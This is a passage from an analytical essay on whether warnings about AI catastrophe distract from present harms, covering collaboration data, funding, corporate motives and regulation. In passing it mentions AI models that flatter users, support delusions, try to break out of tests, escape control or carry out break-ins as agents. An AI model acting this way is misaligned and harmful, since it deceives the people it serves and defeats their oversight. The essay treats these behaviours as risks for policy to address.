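It may be smaller than 83.1% suggests, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, had matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. Let *s* be the number of collaborations within safety, *e* the number within ethics and *c* the number between them. Then

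*s* / (*s* + *c*) = 0.735 and *e* / (*e* + *c*) = 0.682,

which together give

(*s* + *e*) / (*s* + *e* + *c*) ≈ 0.831.

The three percentages are therefore consistent if every author belongs to one of two groups. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either assigned each mixed author to one group or left mixed authors out of this calculation. If they did the latter, the headline figure excludes the people most likely to work with both communities.

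Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58.0% of those chains. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this dependence therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, and arises because a few prolific authors connect the whole network, as in many fields.

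The distance between safety and ethics researchers is also less dramatic than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" implies. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was 15.0%, so ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected this closely to each other than to safety researchers.

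None of this shows that one community grows at the other's expense. Heart surgeons and dentists seldom write papers together, but that isn't evidence that heart surgery harms dentistry. Evidence of competition would have to show that one field loses something when the other gains. Researchers could, for example, study whether fewer students choose to work on bias after their university opens a centre for AI safety.

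Safety and ethics research seem likely to compete for some talent, because a doctoral student writes only one thesis. But a new safety centre could also attract people who would otherwise have built chatbots, which would take nobody from ethics research. Even if the two fields don't compete, working separately may cause each to miss methods the other has developed. Roytburg and Miller suggest shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

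### Money

Announcements by large funders give some idea of the sums going to each kind of risk, though no single set of accounts covers both. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. That October, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on AI's effects on areas such as democracy, education, culture and work. In October 2026 thezvi's newsletter *AI #189* listed a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for helping AI companies inspect each other.

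These amounts cover different periods and leave out government funding and the companies' own research, so they can't show which kind of work gets more money. They do show that work on the human effects of AI can attract a great deal of philanthropic money while warnings of extinction are common.

Even complete totals wouldn't show whether one cause takes money from the other. Suppose a donor gives £10 million to research on loss of control. If he would otherwise have spent it on himself, research on present harms loses nothing. If he would have given £4 million of it to lawyers for families accused of fraud because of faulty software, those families lose £4 million worth of legal help. The distraction argument is about the second kind of donor, and nobody knows how common such donors are. The argument is more plausible for a government science budget, because ministers often fix the total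 before they divide it. Even then, whether the transfer does harm on balance depends on what the next pound would have achieved in each place.

Critics also argue that talk of extinction brings money to the companies building AI. Swoboda and colleagues question whether this effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment, since its success made people both invest in AI and worry about where it was heading. Investors who put more money into AI companies also don't necessarily take it from work on present harms.

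Names can also affect which work gets funded. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the term "artificial intelligence" as a marketing device from the beginning. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it in a 1955 grant proposal because they needed a label that would join several research problems and appeal to a funder. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the name "AI safety" has a similar influence today. A donor who gives to a fund with that name may assume that it supports work on how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, when its managers fund only work on misalignment.

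### What companies gain from warnings

The writer Kenan Malik says in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (2024) that The Observer printed an essay of his under a headline accusing technology giants of "inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny". Discussing the alarm of September 2026, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that most alarmists inside the industry want people to accept AI as inevitable, so that the public asks only how to build it and not whether anyone should. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is more cautious. She told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the warnings may be partly marketing for some people, and urged the public to be wary of companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk".

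Coxon is a poor example of someone who warns about AI to sell it. He had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six to receive any of his shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also suggested that companies might have to pause work on more capable models. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians used the warnings to call for hearings and pauses, just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth before selling shares to the public. It concludes that the warnings were "a massive failure" as marketing. It adds that whistleblowers can gain from book deals and podcast appearances, though this doesn't make them wrong.

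However, we can infer little about executives' motives from Coxon's honesty, and a sincere warning can still help to sell a product. A hospital might order more of a painkiller after hearing a worried chemist call it dangerously strong. Even a pause can look self-interested. Breakthrough Journal reports that some people suspect industry leaders called for a slower pace because they wanted to spend less on a race nobody can win. Critics can therefore explain the same warning as an attempt to speed up spending on AI or to slow it down, which makes their accusation hard to test.

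Companies' private lobbying is better evidence. In October 2026 thezvi, in *AI #191*, reported that a draft federal bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress had leaked, and described the bill as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. If that description is fair, a company that warns of catastrophe was also seeking lighter rules on it. This supports the suspicion that companies want to write their own rules. It fits less well with the idea that they talk about catastrophe to escape rules on present harms, since that would give them no reason to weaken the rules on catastrophe.

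Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could draw attention away from current harms. But they find that companies have recently publicly expressed strong concern about immediate harms, at least those that could damage their brands.

People who want less regulation also use the distraction argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the notion of imminent AGI "has been a distraction and harmful", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Stilgoe wants governments to stop worrying about superintelligence so that they can regulate the AI people use now, whereas some of Krishnan's colleagues in Washington fear that regulation will stifle the industry. A company could quote either man to argue against all new rules.

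### Laws for present harms and for catastrophe

A committee of the British House of Lords took a position close to Stilgoe's. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It did not rule out catastrophe. Its examples of near-term risks were mostly about security, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, so a government that followed its advice could still neglect loneliness and the loss of skills.

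Recent rules address very different dangers.

| Rules | Main danger they address | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI services, in effect since 15 July 2026 | Emotional dependence on chatbots | In the draft of December 2025, reminders to take a break after two hours, and no services designed to replace human company |
| The EU AI Act's labelling duties | Deception | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content |
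| The EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Large-scale harm | Developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

China's rules respond to a danger much like the one in Leo XIV's message, and they took effect while researchers and executives were frequently warning about superintelligence. In a single session, California's legislature passed one law that requires developers of the most advanced models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and another that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide. The governor signed both in autumn 2025. So legislators can deal with both kinds of risk, though nobody knows whether they would have passed stronger laws on chatbots without the warnings about superintelligence.

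Stilgoe's objection is stronger as a point about how governments write laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model falls under its strictest duties for general-purpose AI if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a reasonable way to find systems that might escape control, but it would miss a small program that wrongly accuses poor families of benefit fraud, which needs far less computing power. Those families depend on other parts of the Act, and a country that copied only the duties for powerful models would leave them unprotected.

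Official advice can narrow in the same way. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, for example, left out bias, privacy and copyright, though other bodies may cover them. Roytburg and Miller find the opposite gap in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which gives detailed guidance on fairness but doesn't discuss long-term catastrophe.

### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Some measures would help with both kinds of risk. An independent auditor with full access to a model could check whether it flatters its users as well as whether it tries to break out of a test. How much Illinois's law on AI audits helps with each kind of risk therefore depends on what auditors have to examine. If a law requires auditors to check only for catastrophic risks, a company could pass every audit with a chatbot that supports its users' delusions.

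Companies could report break-ins by their AI agents and suicides among their users to a single authority, which might notice that a fault in training had contributed to both. But someone may grow dependent on a chatbot over a year without any single event to report, so the authority would also need long-term studies.

Slower development, which Leo also asked for in the encyclical, would give safety researchers as well as schools and courts more time. But pausing work on new models would leave the old ones available, so a pupil could still use last year's chatbot to do her homework.

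Reducing present harms may also make catastrophe less likely, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario implies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that existing AI could affect already recognised dangers without becoming superintelligent. Efforts to counter forged videos may address both kinds of risk, since a country whose citizens trust no official statement would struggle to organise vaccinations in a pandemic.

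In other cases people have to choose which risk to reduce. When a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine it for bias and small firms can use it without depending on a few large ones. But the company can't take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Many who worry about corporate power therefore favour publication, and many who worry about loss of control oppose it for the most capable models. More attention to both risks won't remove this disagreement, because the company must either publish the weights or withhold them.

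New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to take emergency powers and suspend freedoms. It notes that the investor Peter Thiel, an early critic of fear-driven regulation, had invested in AI companies, but says the warning deserves attention anyway. A government that licensed only two or three companies to build advanced AI might find them easier to supervise, but it would also further concentrate power, which was among the risks that most concerned Saeri and colleagues' experts.

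Reducing one human harm can also worsen another. To notice that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to analyse conversations in which she may be discussing her marriage or her health. A rule that protects her from loneliness could therefore reduce her privacy.

### The reverse complaint

People who fear catastrophe from AI sometimes complain that present harms get too much attention. In February 2026 thezvi wrote in *AI #156 Part 2* that people hate AI "mostly for the wrong reasons". On this view, politicians could satisfy angry voters by limiting data centres and labelling images, while doing nothing about the danger of extinction. Transformer criticised the Pope's encyclical on similar grounds.

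*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Like the argument from scale, this is a good reason to keep studying catastrophe, but it doesn't show how much of the budget should go to that research.

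People may also worry too little about extinction, even when they accept that it could happen, because they struggle to imagine it. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* describes the "Promethean gap", an idea the philosopher Günther Anders developed after Hiroshima. Anders thought that people had become able to produce effects far larger than they could imagine. They can picture one dead child, but the end of humanity remains an abstraction, and losing control of a superintelligence is harder to picture than a mushroom cloud.

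Hoes and Gilardi's results fit this account, since participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But they may simply have judged the odds sensibly. Véliz thinks low estimates are probably closer to the truth, and cites a study in which experienced forecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Greater concern about bias also doesn't prove that people think less about extinction as a result. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, so it is hard to argue that the public never hears about extinction.

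Anger about present harms could help those who fear catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) points out that people who protest against data centres mostly object to water and power bills, noise and ruined landscapes. It also reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, while only 15% think there is enough regulation now. Campaigners who fear extinction also want such a regulator, and they could win it with the support of people who object only to the local effects of data centres, provided the law also lets the regulator inspect the AI models inside them.
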